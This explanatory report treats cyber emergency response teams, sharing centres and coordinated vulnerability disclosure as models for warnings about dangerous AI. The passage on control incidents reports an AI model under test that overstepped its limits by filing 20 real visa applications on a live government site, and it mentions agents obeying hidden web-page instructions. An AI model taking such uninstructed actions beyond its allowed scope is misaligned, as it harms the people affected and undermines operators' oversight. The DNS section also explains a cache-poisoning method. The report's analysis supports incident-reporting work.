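# Cyber emergency response teams and information-sharing centres as models for AI warning

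## Response teams, sharing centres and what an AI warning is

A computer emergency response team (CERT), also called a computer security incident response team (CSIRT), is a group of specialists who take in reports of computer security problems, coordinate the response and issue warnings. The first opened at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, and by 2015 there were 316 in 69 countries, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). Many national governments now run such teams. Firms in many industries have also set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), membership bodies through which competitors exchange news of attacks.

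People who worry about how news of dangerous AI would travel have taken these institutions as a model. The White House proposed an AI-ISAC in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and three federal agencies published guidance in October 2026 on incidents in which an AI system oversteps the limits its operator set. An AI warning is news of a dangerous AI capability, flaw or behaviour that reaches people able to act on it, in time to prevent or limit harm. The news might concern a model's skill at breaking into computers, a weakness that lets users get round its safeguards, or an action that nobody asked it to take.

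The last part of that definition matters because it excludes correct messages that arrive after the damage or reach people who cannot act on them. The event that led to the first response team produced such a message.

### The Morris worm and the founding of CERT/CC

On the evening of 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the Internet, then a research network of about 60,000 computers. The program was a worm, which runs and spreads by itself, whereas a virus attaches to another program. It entered computers through flaws in common utility software and by guessing passwords. It destroyed no files, but so many copies built up on some machines that they could do no other work.

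Eugene Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, used electronic mail and mailing lists to reconstruct the night of the worm hour by hour. The worm started at about 5 p.m. Eastern time, and staff at Stanford found it at 9 p.m. By early morning it had infected thousands of computers, according to GAO (1989), the investigative office of the US Congress. The usual total of 6,000 is uncertain. *With Microscope and Tweezers*, by the MIT group that analysed the worm, traces it to MIT staff, who told a television crew they guessed that a tenth of their own 2,000 machines were infected. Reporters applied that share to the whole Internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users over the network estimated 1,000 to 3,000. Nobody could settle the total because no one was responsible for counting infected machines.

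At 3:34 a.m. Andy Sudduth of Harvard, whom Morris had telephoned, posted an anonymous message to a mailing list on the Internet's technical workings, with three brief instructions for stopping the worm. Spafford reports that overloaded machines and networks delayed the message for well over 24 hours, and the MIT group concluded that it "did almost no good". University experts had cleared most sites by Friday evening, and government staff played a small part.

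During those days, Bill Scherlis and Stephen Squires of DARPA, the US defence research agency that had paid for the early network, spent 72 hours answering telephone calls and coordinating the groups at Berkeley and MIT. According to Claims Journal, neither wanted to do it again. Scherlis wrote a memo proposing a "National Computer Infection Action Team". On 14 November DARPA's deputy director for research ran into the head of the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon, and the two agreed to put the team there. In December DARPA (1988) announced a Computer Emergency Response Team for the research users of the Internet. The first emergency call came that night from a federal laboratory on the West Coast with an intruder in its computers, and the team's response took ten days.

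GAO described the new team as a coordination centre of five people, with more than 100 specialists on call. It had no authority over anyone, so its staff could only recommend fixes to universities or software companies, and they knew that people would follow the advice only if the team first earned credibility. DARPA expected to fund it for three to five years, until users valued it enough for other funding to appear. GAO thought the arrangement insufficient and asked for an interagency group that could set security policy for the whole Internet.

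Other teams soon followed, beginning with one for the Department of Energy, but they had trouble communicating because their languages, time zones and working conventions differed. After a second worm exposed the problem in October 1989, the teams formed an association in 1990, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST).

### What each kind of body handles

The Pittsburgh centre, now the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), deals mainly with software flaws. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, or in the way someone has set it up, that an intruder could use. An exploit is the code or method that uses it, and a patch is a change to the program that fixes it. GAO's report describes intrusions in the weeks after the worm that involved all three. In October 1988 programmers at Berkeley sent out a patch for a vulnerability in a file-transfer program, but in November and December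 intruders exploited it at the Mitre Corporation and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Mitre had patched many of its computers but missed the one the intruders found. Some of Livermore's machines ran another company's software, and that company had not yet issued a patch.

People who find software vulnerabilities can report them to CERT/CC. Its staff privately pass the report to the software's maker, help the two sides agree on timing, and publish an advisory on the flaw and its fix. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a client note from the law firm K&L Gates on a new federal clearinghouse for software flaws, dates this coordinating role to 1988.

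A national response team has wider duties, and issuing warnings is only one of them. In the United States the job belongs to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Much of what is reported to it concerns cyber incidents, which federal law defines as events that actually or imminently endanger, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system, or that break, or threaten to break, the law or security rules. CISA receives reports from the organisations affected, helps some of them recover, and sends out alerts on the methods and flaws involved so that others can protect themselves. CISA's (2024) draft national plan for large incidents divides the work into four lines of effort: repairing the victim's systems, pursuing the attackers, supplying intelligence, and the victim's own response.

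An ISAC serves the firms of one sector, such as banking or electricity. Its members mainly share threat indicators, which are technical signs that an attack is under way or being prepared, such as the network address intruders are using or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. A bank that spots one sends it to the ISAC, whose staff pass it to the other members so that they can block the same attacker. The staff leave out the bank's name if the bank prefers. Members also share accounts of incidents and advice on defence. Outsiders usually see little of this information.

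In practice, the three kinds of body overlap. CISA, for instance, receives flaw reports through a web platform that CERT/CC built and runs. But each kind starts with different information, which affects what it could do with news about an AI system.

### Incidents in which the AI system is the source

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance published in October by NIST, NSA and CISA, provides vocabulary for AI warnings. NIST is the federal standards institute and NSA is the signals intelligence agency. "Super intelligence" is the present US administration's term for AI. The guidance is voluntary and is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to pursue a goal with little human supervision.

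The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep it under human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an agent carries out a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, the agencies count that action as instructed, so they do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. An event can be a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the developer.

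The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from cyber incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without being directed to causes both. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment, moves machinery or contacts strangers may cause only a control incident.

Joseph Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, illustrates the difference with a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. Instead, it submitted the real form on a live State Department website, filing 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. A response team searching those systems for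 a break-in would have found none, and anything that needed fixing was in the model and the test.

A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An example is engineers discovering that a supposedly closed test had an open Internet connection that no agent used. Hoefer argues for collecting such cases for the same reason other safety fields do, which is that a run of close calls can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident reveals what failed once. The federal definition of a cyber incident already covers imminent danger to a system, so some events that a security team would log as incidents would count as near misses in AI. Comparisons of counts between the two fields need to allow for this difference.

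The agencies have not quite settled the boundary. In its press release on the guidance, NSA (2026) describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, but the definition in the guidance does not require real-world impacts. A laboratory that worked from the press release might therefore leave out an event that never got beyond its own test machines, the sort of event other laboratories would most want to hear about early.

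AI warnings could also be needed for events other than control incidents. In slides from May 2026, NIST had tried a broader split between AI as the object of an attack and AI as the subject, with harm from misuse and harm from malfunction both under the second heading. The October definition leaves out misuse. If a criminal has a model write malicious code, no control incident has occurred, because the model was following instructions. There is also no control incident when evaluators find that a new model can do something dangerous on request. A channel that carried only control incidents would miss both discoveries, though either could call for a warning.

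### Five steps from notice to action

For any warning to work, someone must notice the danger and report it, someone must check the report, and the right people must hear of it and act. The 1988 worm is a convenient test case because participants recorded what went wrong at each step.

People were fairly good at noticing the signs, though several misread them. Staff at MIT's Media Lab took the worm for a local program running out of control, killed its processes and went out for dinner before realising what it was. Spafford, at Purdue University, assumed a hardware fault and asked for a restart.

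GAO found that users at many sites did not know whom to tell about the worm, or how. In Spafford's chronology, the first call to the government's National Computer Security Center came at 6:45 a.m., almost 14 hours after the worm started. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer turned security writer, made the call on his own initiative.

Nobody had the job of checking warnings or fixes, either. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting advice on fixes and had no specialist on site to tell them which to trust. Sudduth's message was anonymous and ended with the hope that it was all a hoax, so even people who received it had little reason to believe it.

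The worm and the warnings about it travelled over the same network, which made it hard to reach the right people. Many sites disconnected for safety and so lost access to the fixes. The Media Lab posted a notice that it would refuse outside mail until somebody found a cure and a way of "telling everyone how to do it without using email". A warning that Spafford sent at 8:18 a.m. did not reach the University of Maryland until 9 p.m. By Spafford's account, people at Berkeley and MIT also knew for more than 12 hours that the first patch was not enough by itself, but did not publish this.

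Action was the slowest step. Berkeley posted patches within two days, but more than a month later several software companies had reportedly supplied none. Officials at one large vendor told GAO that a single fix required about 12 different patches for their various machines, and that sending a patch to thousands of customers could cost millions of dollars. At the sites that needed the patches, system managers were often researchers doing the job part-time, and some sites did not know who their system managers were. Some managers also feared that a new version would introduce new errors.

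Compared with this record, CERT's design seems to cover only the middle of the sequence, where a report needs somewhere to go and someone competent to check it and pass it on. DARPA gave it the tasks of coordinating in emergencies, handling information about vulnerabilities and fixes, and raising awareness. The sites and software makers remained responsible for noticing problems and acting on them, and CERT had no power over either group.

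Having a place to report break-ins did not guarantee that organisations would report them. *Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35* (2023), published by CERIAS, Spafford's research centre at Purdue, says that organisations still refuse to disclose break-ins, that government agencies too often classify or tightly restrict what they learn, and that shared information is frequently incomplete or late. This is the judgement of one practitioner who had watched the whole history, not a measurement.

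The questions for AI are which of the five steps the cyber bodies perform well, and which of those strengths would carry over. The answers may differ from step to step. Noticing and reporting could be harder for AI. Anyone with a copy of a program can look for its flaws, and the worm was obvious on thousands of machines in a night, but a control incident inside a laboratory's test system may be visible only to the laboratory. Acting could be easier, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it in one place, without waiting for thousands of part-time system managers. That advantage disappears once a developer has released the model for anyone to download, because nobody can then recall the copies.

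## How a software flaw is reported, fixed and published

Someone who finds a flaw in a program can tell the vendor, the company or project that makes it, and let the vendor decide when to tell the public. Google's researchers worked that way for more than a decade. Project Zero (2019), the Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used products, reports that many fixes took over six months and some never came. The finder can also publish at once, which alerts attackers and users at the same time. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes the flaw once a fix exists or a deadline passes. The period of secrecy is called the embargo. This approach depends on a patch being able to remove the flaw, which is more often true of ordinary programs than of AI models.

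### A report's path through CERT/CC

People usually report flaws to CERT/CC through a web form and may stay anonymous. CERT/CC commits to replying within three days. Its analysts try to confirm the facts and then decide whether to take the case. They turn down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they lack the time, and advise those finders to contact the vendor directly. They usually take cases that involve several vendors, a protocol that much of the Internet depends on, a dispute that needs a mediator, or a finder who wants to stay anonymous.

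The analysts then contact the vendor and pass on the finder's name unless the finder objects. Reaching every affected vendor is harder, because companies build one another's code into their products. A flaw in a small library for reading images can affect phones and cameras whose makers have never examined the library. CERT/CC calls these makers downstream vendors. Where possible, it helps the original vendor send them the patch privately before publication. If the original vendor does not answer, CERT/CC tries to warn them itself. It cannot identify all of them, and its guide to cases that go wrong, *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, has a separate entry for flaws that affect unknown downstream vendors.

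CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows staff to share information about a flaw before publication with anyone they trust who can contribute to a solution. That can include vendors whose products turn out to be unaffected, outside experts, the centre's sponsors, and critical infrastructure sites that staff think are at risk.

Since 2020 the parties to a case have communicated through VINCE, CERT/CC's web platform. Before that, CERT/CC staff relayed messages between them, largely by email. CERT/CC (2020) told vendors that it was intentionally giving up its role as "central communications hub". Each case now has a private discussion with a list of participants, all of whom can read every post (CERT/CC, *General Policy Questions*). Vendors can still exchange private messages with the analysts. Each vendor records whether the flaw affects its products and may add a statement, which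 CERT/CC publishes even if its analysts disagree. The shared discussion saves time, but it also lets competitors learn of one another's weaknesses before the public does.

CISA also used VINCE until 17 September 2026, when it moved to VINCE-NT, a successor that it hosts and manages itself. Anyone reporting a flaw to CISA should now use the new system (Poireault, 2026, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*). CISA planned to move its open cases over within weeks and leave the old records where they were (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). CERT/CC still takes reports and publishes its own notes.

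Before publication, the flaw needs a number from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each flaw one identifier so that a vendor's advisory and a customer's scanning tool refer to the same thing. Many vendors have authority to number flaws in their own products, and CERT/CC prefers to let them. It issues the number itself if no affected vendor has that authority, if the vendor declines, or if several vendors are involved and it is unclear who should act.

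A week or two before the chosen date, the coordinators show a draft to the vendors and the finder. On the day, CERT/CC publishes a Vulnerability Note, and the vendors and the finder usually publish advisories too. Whoever issued the CVE number adds a record to the CVE list, and NIST adds an entry to its National Vulnerability Database.

CERT/CC's *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)*, a note published on 16 November 2026, shows the kind of flaw that reaches this stage. Apple's file system can treat a file name spelled with "ß" and one spelled with "ss" as the same name. Several archive tools and other programs compared names character by character, so an attacker could use the second spelling to overwrite a file that the program was protecting. Each vendor had to fix its own program, and several had issued CVE numbers and patches by the time the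 note appeared.

### The publication deadline

CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. Its step-by-step guide counts the 45 days from the first attempt to contact the vendor, which makes little difference if staff forward reports promptly. CERT/CC publishes sooner if there is evidence of attacks, and later if the repair requires a change to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. Staff also negotiate publication dates with vendors.

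CERT/CC (2000) announced the 45-day rule that October, and critics attacked it from both sides. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Government Technology that attackers "don't need 45 days", though he thought CERT/CC could not satisfy both camps. In its present policy, CERT/CC defends the limit against calls for 30 or 15 days, arguing that large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet, so a shorter limit would not realistically help.

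From 2021, Google's Project Zero gave vendors 90 days, plus 30 more after a patch so that users could install it. On 13 November 2026, *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) replaced this with a single fixed period that will shrink in stages. Silvanovich argues that attackers with AI models can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so the extra 30 days protect nobody, and that other people are now more likely to find the same flaw during the embargo. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set shorter limits for flaws that the company's researchers find in other people's software.

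| | Days from report to publication | If a patch comes early | If attackers already use the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 | Date agreed with vendor and finder | Usually sooner |
| Project Zero | 90; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | No change, unless the vendor asks for earlier publication | Separate Google policy, with a 7-day deadline |
| Anthropic | 90; for reports from 1 January 2027, 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for others | Full technical details 30 days after the patch, instead of 45 | 7 |

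Vendors whom Project Zero consulted objected to a sudden cut in the deadline. They warned that publication would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. Engineers might also fix flaws that had a deadline before more serious ones that did not, and a vendor that could not meet the deadline might stop trying. Because of these concerns, Silvanovich phased the change in over 14 months.

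### Why a shared flaw needs a neutral coordinator

When several vendors' products share a flaw, the first vendor to release a patch exposes the others' customers, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program for clues to the flaw. The vendors therefore need to publish on the same day. To agree on a date, they have to tell someone that their products are unsafe and not yet fixed. A vendor running this process would have its own release schedule to protect and a commercial interest in what its rivals disclose. The finder may lack the contacts or time to run it. CERT/CC lists inexperienced finders, cases with many parties, disputes and threats to infrastructure among the reasons to bring in a coordinator.

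As in 1988, CERT/CC cannot compel anyone. It decides what appears on its own website and when, but the finder can still publish at any time. The arrangement depends on each party expecting the others to keep quiet.

The best-known test of this process came in early 2008, when Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher at the firm IOActive, found a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), the Internet's directory. DNS turns a name, such as a bank's web address, into the numerical address of a computer. A DNS server that has looked up a name keeps the answer for a while to save time. Kaminsky found a quick way to make these servers store false answers, so that users who typed the right address would reach an attacker's computer.

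Engineers already knew that an attacker could send forged replies to a server's question. Each question carried a random number with 65,536 possible values, and the forger had to guess it before the true answer arrived. A forger who failed had to wait until the stored answer expired, often a day later. Kaminsky saw that an attacker could avoid the wait by asking about one made-up name after another in the same domain. Each name gave the attacker a new chance immediately, and the forged reply to any of them could carry false directions for the whole domain. The flaw was in the protocol's design, so it affected most of the industry's DNS software. The fix was to randomise the port from which the server sends its question as well, which multiplied the guesses an attacker needed by many thousands.

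Kaminsky told Paul Vixie, whose organisation maintained the most widely used DNS program, and on 31 March 2008 sixteen engineers met at Microsoft's headquarters to plan a joint fix. They chose the port change partly because it revealed little about the flaw. CERT/CC helped contact vendors. The group kept the flaw secret until 8 July, when Microsoft, Cisco and others released patches together and CERT/CC published its note.

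Kaminsky then asked other researchers not to speculate about the details until he presented them at a conference on 6 August, so that network operators would have about a month to install the patches. Operators had 13 days before the details came out. On 21 July Thomas Dullien, a researcher known as Halvar Flake, posted a guess that was close to the truth. Matasano, a security firm that Kaminsky had briefed, then confirmed it in a post. Matasano quickly removed the post, but copies had already spread, and working attack code was public by 23 July. Before the end of the month an attacker had redirected some customers of an AT&T server in Texas. Apple released its patch on 31 July.

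The embargo held through the slowest part of the work, getting rival vendors to release on the same date, but broke while the patches were still being installed. A test on Kaminsky's website gives a rough idea of how installation progressed. In the first days after the patches came out, 86% of the people who used the test depended on a vulnerable server, and about two weeks later 52% did. These were volunteers who had heard about the problem, so the Internet as a whole was probably further behind.

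### Spectre and Meltdown

Nine years later, a larger embargo, on the Spectre and Meltdown flaws, left out the coordinators. The flaws lie in the way modern processors save time by running instructions before it is clear whether they will be needed. This leaves traces from which one program can infer another's data, such as passwords. Project Zero reported the flaws to the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, and other researchers found them independently in the following months.

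The repair required changes to processors' internal code and to operating systems, and Project Zero suspended its 90-day limit, which it did for only ten of 2,103 reports up to July 2025. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018, but outsiders had noticed unexplained changes to the Linux operating system, and on 2 January the news site The Register worked out much of the story. Google and the chip makers went public the next day, 216 days after the first report.

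Art Manion of CERT/CC told a Senate committee that July that his centre had learned of the flaws when the public did. The centre had to write its first note in a hurry and recommended replacing the processor, which almost nobody could do. The staff soon changed the advice to installing updates. Intel told Congress that it had not informed US-CERT, the government's response team at the time, because it had seen no sign of attacks. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Intel had meanwhile briefed some large customers, including the Chinese firms Lenovo and Alibaba.

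Intel's choice had some logic. Each extra person who knows about a flaw may leak it, and a government that learns of one may want to use it. Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports with third parties, and says that when others do so it has seen a higher risk of leaks, slower patches and arbitrary decisions about who is told. But the companies did share this flaw, and they told customers rather than the teams whose job was to advise everybody else. Even a few days' notice to CERT/CC would probably have spared the public a useless first warning.

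### Evidence on deadlines

The case for a deadline depends on whether vendors work faster when publication is near and on how much publication helps attackers. Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and co-authors at Carnegie Mellon studied both questions in the 2000s, partly using CERT/CC's own records.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Hao Xu, 2008) models a vendor that pays the full cost of making a patch but bears only part of the harm its users suffer while they wait. Such a vendor typically releases the patch later than would be best for society. A body like CERT/CC can correct this by shortening the protected period, which is the time the vendor has before the flaw is made public. In the model, a longer period does not always lead to a better patch.

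Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010) then measured how publishing a flaw affects the speed of patching in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They combined CERT/CC's records with SecurityFocus, a public database of flaws, to see when vendors released patches and whether the flaw was already public. Their statistical method estimates the chance that a vendor still without a patch will release one at a given moment, allowing for differences such as the flaw's severity. Publication multiplied that chance by nearly two and a half. For a vendor with a steady 1% chance of releasing the patch on any day, that increase would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were faster than commercial vendors. Vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed.

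The result is good evidence that publishing a flaw speeds its patch. It is weaker evidence about deadlines, which add the threat of publication, because it compares flaws already public with flaws still secret. The flaws were also not assigned to the two groups at random. People sometimes publish a flaw because attacks have begun, and an attack would hurry the vendor anyway. Finally, the data predate the regular monthly patch schedules that large vendors now keep.

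Project Zero's figures are more direct evidence about the threat of publication. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day extension. The team published the remaining 60 without a patch. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. There is no control group for these figures. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that came without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from slower handling of other finders' reports.

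Recent results cast doubt on whether the same pressure will work at 30 days. On 3 November 2026 Project Zero's public tracking page, *Reporting Transparency*, listed 57 of the year's reports as resolved. Vendors had resolved 36 of them within 60 days and only 19 within 30. These figures exclude reports that were still open. Another six reports had passed the 90-day limit without a fix. Five of the six concerned Google's own Android software or Pixel phones, and the oldest of these dated from March.

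In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used honeypots, decoy computers that record what attackers try. When a vendor patched a flaw that had been secret, attacks on it jumped and then declined. Attackers had learned of the flaw from the patch, and users who had not installed the patch were worse off for a time. Silvanovich's argument about AI concerns a much faster version of this effect.

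### Where the process fails

Some vendors never answer a private report. In August 2016 a researcher, Andrew Rollins, told Netgear about a flaw that let a malicious web page take over several of its home routers. He heard nothing and published the flaw in early December. CERT/CC then advised owners to consider switching the routers off, and Netgear released trial versions of a fix within days of the publicity. From January 2027 Anthropic will aim to take a case to an outside coordinator after 15 days without an answer, down from 30 now.

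Leaks can come from inside the trusted group, as the Matasano post did. Microsoft gives selected security firms technical details shortly before it releases patches, so they can update their own products. In March 2012 attack code for a Windows flaw appeared on a Chinese website with material Microsoft had shared through this programme. Microsoft traced the leak to one member, Hangzhou DPTech, and expelled it.

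A patch protects a system only once it is installed. On 8 March 2017 US-CERT warned of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a popular toolkit for building websites, for which a patch existed. The credit-reporting company Equifax circulated the warning internally, but according to GAO's 2018 review, its mailing list was out of date and the notice missed the people responsible for installing the patch. Attackers entered Equifax's systems through the flaw and from May spent 76 days taking records on at least 145 million people. A similar delay can occur before that, when a phone maker has to build a supplier's fix into its own product. To shorten this delay, Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would publicly name the vendor and product within about a week of each report, without technical details, so that downstream makers would know a fix was coming.

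Governments sometimes find a flaw and keep it secret. For years the NSA used a tool called EternalBlue to break into computers through a flaw in Windows. It reportedly told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later, and on 12 May the WannaCry worm used it to lock more than 200,000 computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Most of the victims had not installed the patch, so slow installation was also partly to blame.

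In the United States, officials decide whether to keep a flaw secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which intelligence agencies and civilian departments weigh its value for spying against the danger to the public. The White House published the rules in November 2017. The NSA said in 2015 that it disclosed more than 91% of the flaws it put through review, but that figure does not show how long it had used them first. The argument for keeping a flaw secret depends largely on how unlikely others are to find it. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 secret exploits and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such flaws in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, looked at flaws reported in browsers and phone software and estimated 15 to 20%. The RAND study covered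 flaws that their owners had chosen for stealth, which may explain much of the gap. As models improve, Anthropic is seeing more cases of different finders reporting the same flaw, which weakens the case for secrecy by governments or vendors.

Since 1 September 2021, China has required vendors to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them. The rules also restrict publication before a fix exists and forbid passing unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the vendor. In *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how the ministry shares these reports with other bodies, including ones tied to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably helped Chinese state hackers to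 use more unpublished flaws. A rise in their use of such flaws after the rule's first year fits that explanation but does not establish it.

On 24 November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division privately reported a severe flaw, later named Log4Shell, to the volunteers who maintain Log4j, a logging tool built into a vast number of programs. This followed the practice of coordinated disclosure, but in December China's industry ministry suspended its information-sharing partnership with the division for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. A coordinator who brings a vendor operating in China into an embargo must now allow for the Chinese state learning of the flaw within two days.

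### Who pays for CVE

Every stage after the draft note relies on CVE numbers, and one government contract pays for the CVE list. MITRE, a non-profit that operates research centres for the US government, has run CVE since 1999. On 15 April 2025 a letter leaked in which MITRE warned the programme's board that the contract would expire the next day and predicted damage to national flaw databases, vendors' advisories and incident response. CISA extended the contract for 11 months on 16 April. By then some board members had announced a separate CVE Foundation to reduce the dependence on a single government, and in May the European Union opened its own database of flaws.

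The extension removed the immediate danger, but MITRE still provides the secretariat and CISA still sponsors the programme (MITRE, *Contacting the CVE Program*). In June 2026, lawmakers planned to use the annual defence bill to write CISA's role into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). By August, officials were warning Congress that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

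CISA has turned to the quality of the records as the number of flaws rises, an increase that also prompted the creation of Gold Eagle, the new federal clearinghouse. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that experts were sceptical of the agency's September white paper. They objected that CISA had not dealt with the identifiers that match a flaw to a particular piece of software, and had not released the baseline figures needed to measure improvement. Without a reliable match, a company can receive a correct record of a flaw and still not know that it runs the affected program.

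## Gold Eagle and the rise in flaws found by AI

Coordinated disclosure took shape when serious flaws were slow to find. Project Zero, one of the most skilled teams in the field, reported 2,103 in its first eleven years. According to its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026, all found by its AI models within about a year. Many commercial products contain code from these projects. Many of the flaws were found by Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is especially good at this work. Some of the reports may be false alarms, and the maintainers had patched only 629 of the flaws by that date.

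In July 2026 the US government opened a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to handle the rise in software flaws found by AI. It sends them through the disclosure process that CERT/CC built for reports from people, so it is an early test of how an old warning body performs when it receives many more reports. Gold Eagle deals with flaws in ordinary software, and weaknesses in AI models themselves raise further problems.

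### The order and the launch

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also known as Executive Order 14409. Its section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates federal policy on computer security. The clearinghouse was to keep participants from scanning the same software twice, find flaws and confirm that they were real, and decide which patches should go out first. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could choose whether to take part. Another section addresses the danger from AI models themselves through classified tests of their hacking skills and voluntary early access to the models for the government.

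The White House announced the launch of Gold Eagle on 14 July. The Treasury houses the programme, and CISA and the Pentagon support it. According to Cybersecurity Dive, one reason for putting the Treasury in charge is that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not specified who would run daily operations, how it would protect sensitive data, or how the new body would fit with CISA's existing programmes.

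On a press call covered by Suzanne Smalley in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, a senior official said that engineers from industry and government would rank confirmed flaws and fix them in a way that limited the risk to the companies installing the patches. The clearinghouse was already taking in reports, but its administrators were still building a system to distribute them without leaks. Distribution is a delicate part of any embargo, as the DNS and Windows leaks had shown. The official also said the effort depended on the 2015 Sharing Act, whose legal protections for firms were due to lapse on 30 September.

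The White House (2026) promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before" but did not say how many reports it had received, how many flaws had been fixed or which companies were taking part. WaterISAC, the sharing centre for water utilities, is one participant that has identified itself. In *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*, it told its members that it would pass on anything relevant to the sector and that they could apply to join directly.

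### From clearinghouse to filter

A month later, in a fact sheet of 14 August, CISA described Gold Eagle more narrowly, as a software capability for taking in, validating and removing duplicates from reports of flaws found with AI. According to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026), Gold Eagle helps to check that a flaw is real and that nobody has already reported it. A report that meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure then becomes a case in VINCE and follows the usual process.

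Removing duplicate reports matters more with AI than it did before. Suppose three companies use their models to search the same image library and all find the same flaw. With a filter for duplicates, the library's maintainer receives one report. Without one, the maintainer receives three, with different wording and perhaps different estimates of severity, and has to read them all to discover that they need only one patch.

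According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, people who find flaws should keep submitting conventional reports directly through VINCE, and companies under attack should use the existing incident channels. The alert still lists ranking patch information and delivering it faster among Gold Eagle's functions. Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to install a patch. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to do so through its binding directives, but these generally do not apply to private firms.

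*The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), published by the law firm Faegre Drinker on 8 September, concludes from the fact sheet that the government had "substantially scaled back" the programme, from the broad coordination system described in July to a sorting layer that feeds VINCE. The administration had not announced a reduction, and the fact sheet came from one of several agencies involved, so the evidence for a cutback is a change in how the programme was described. Even so, the most ambitious promise in July was a joint team of engineers to fix flaws, and the August account is about sorting reports.

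### Reports far outnumber patches

Katie Moussouris, who founded the consultancy Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling flaws, argued in July that the government was focusing on the wrong part of the problem. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she wrote that maintainers had patched only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid flaws on Anthropic's dashboard. Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, preserved those figures, which date from 22 May. Anthropic had described the 1,596 flaws as disclosed to maintainers, a looser standard than valid.

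| Anthropic's reports on open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number waiting for a patch tripled. Over those five months, an average of about 21 flaws were reported each day and about three were patched.

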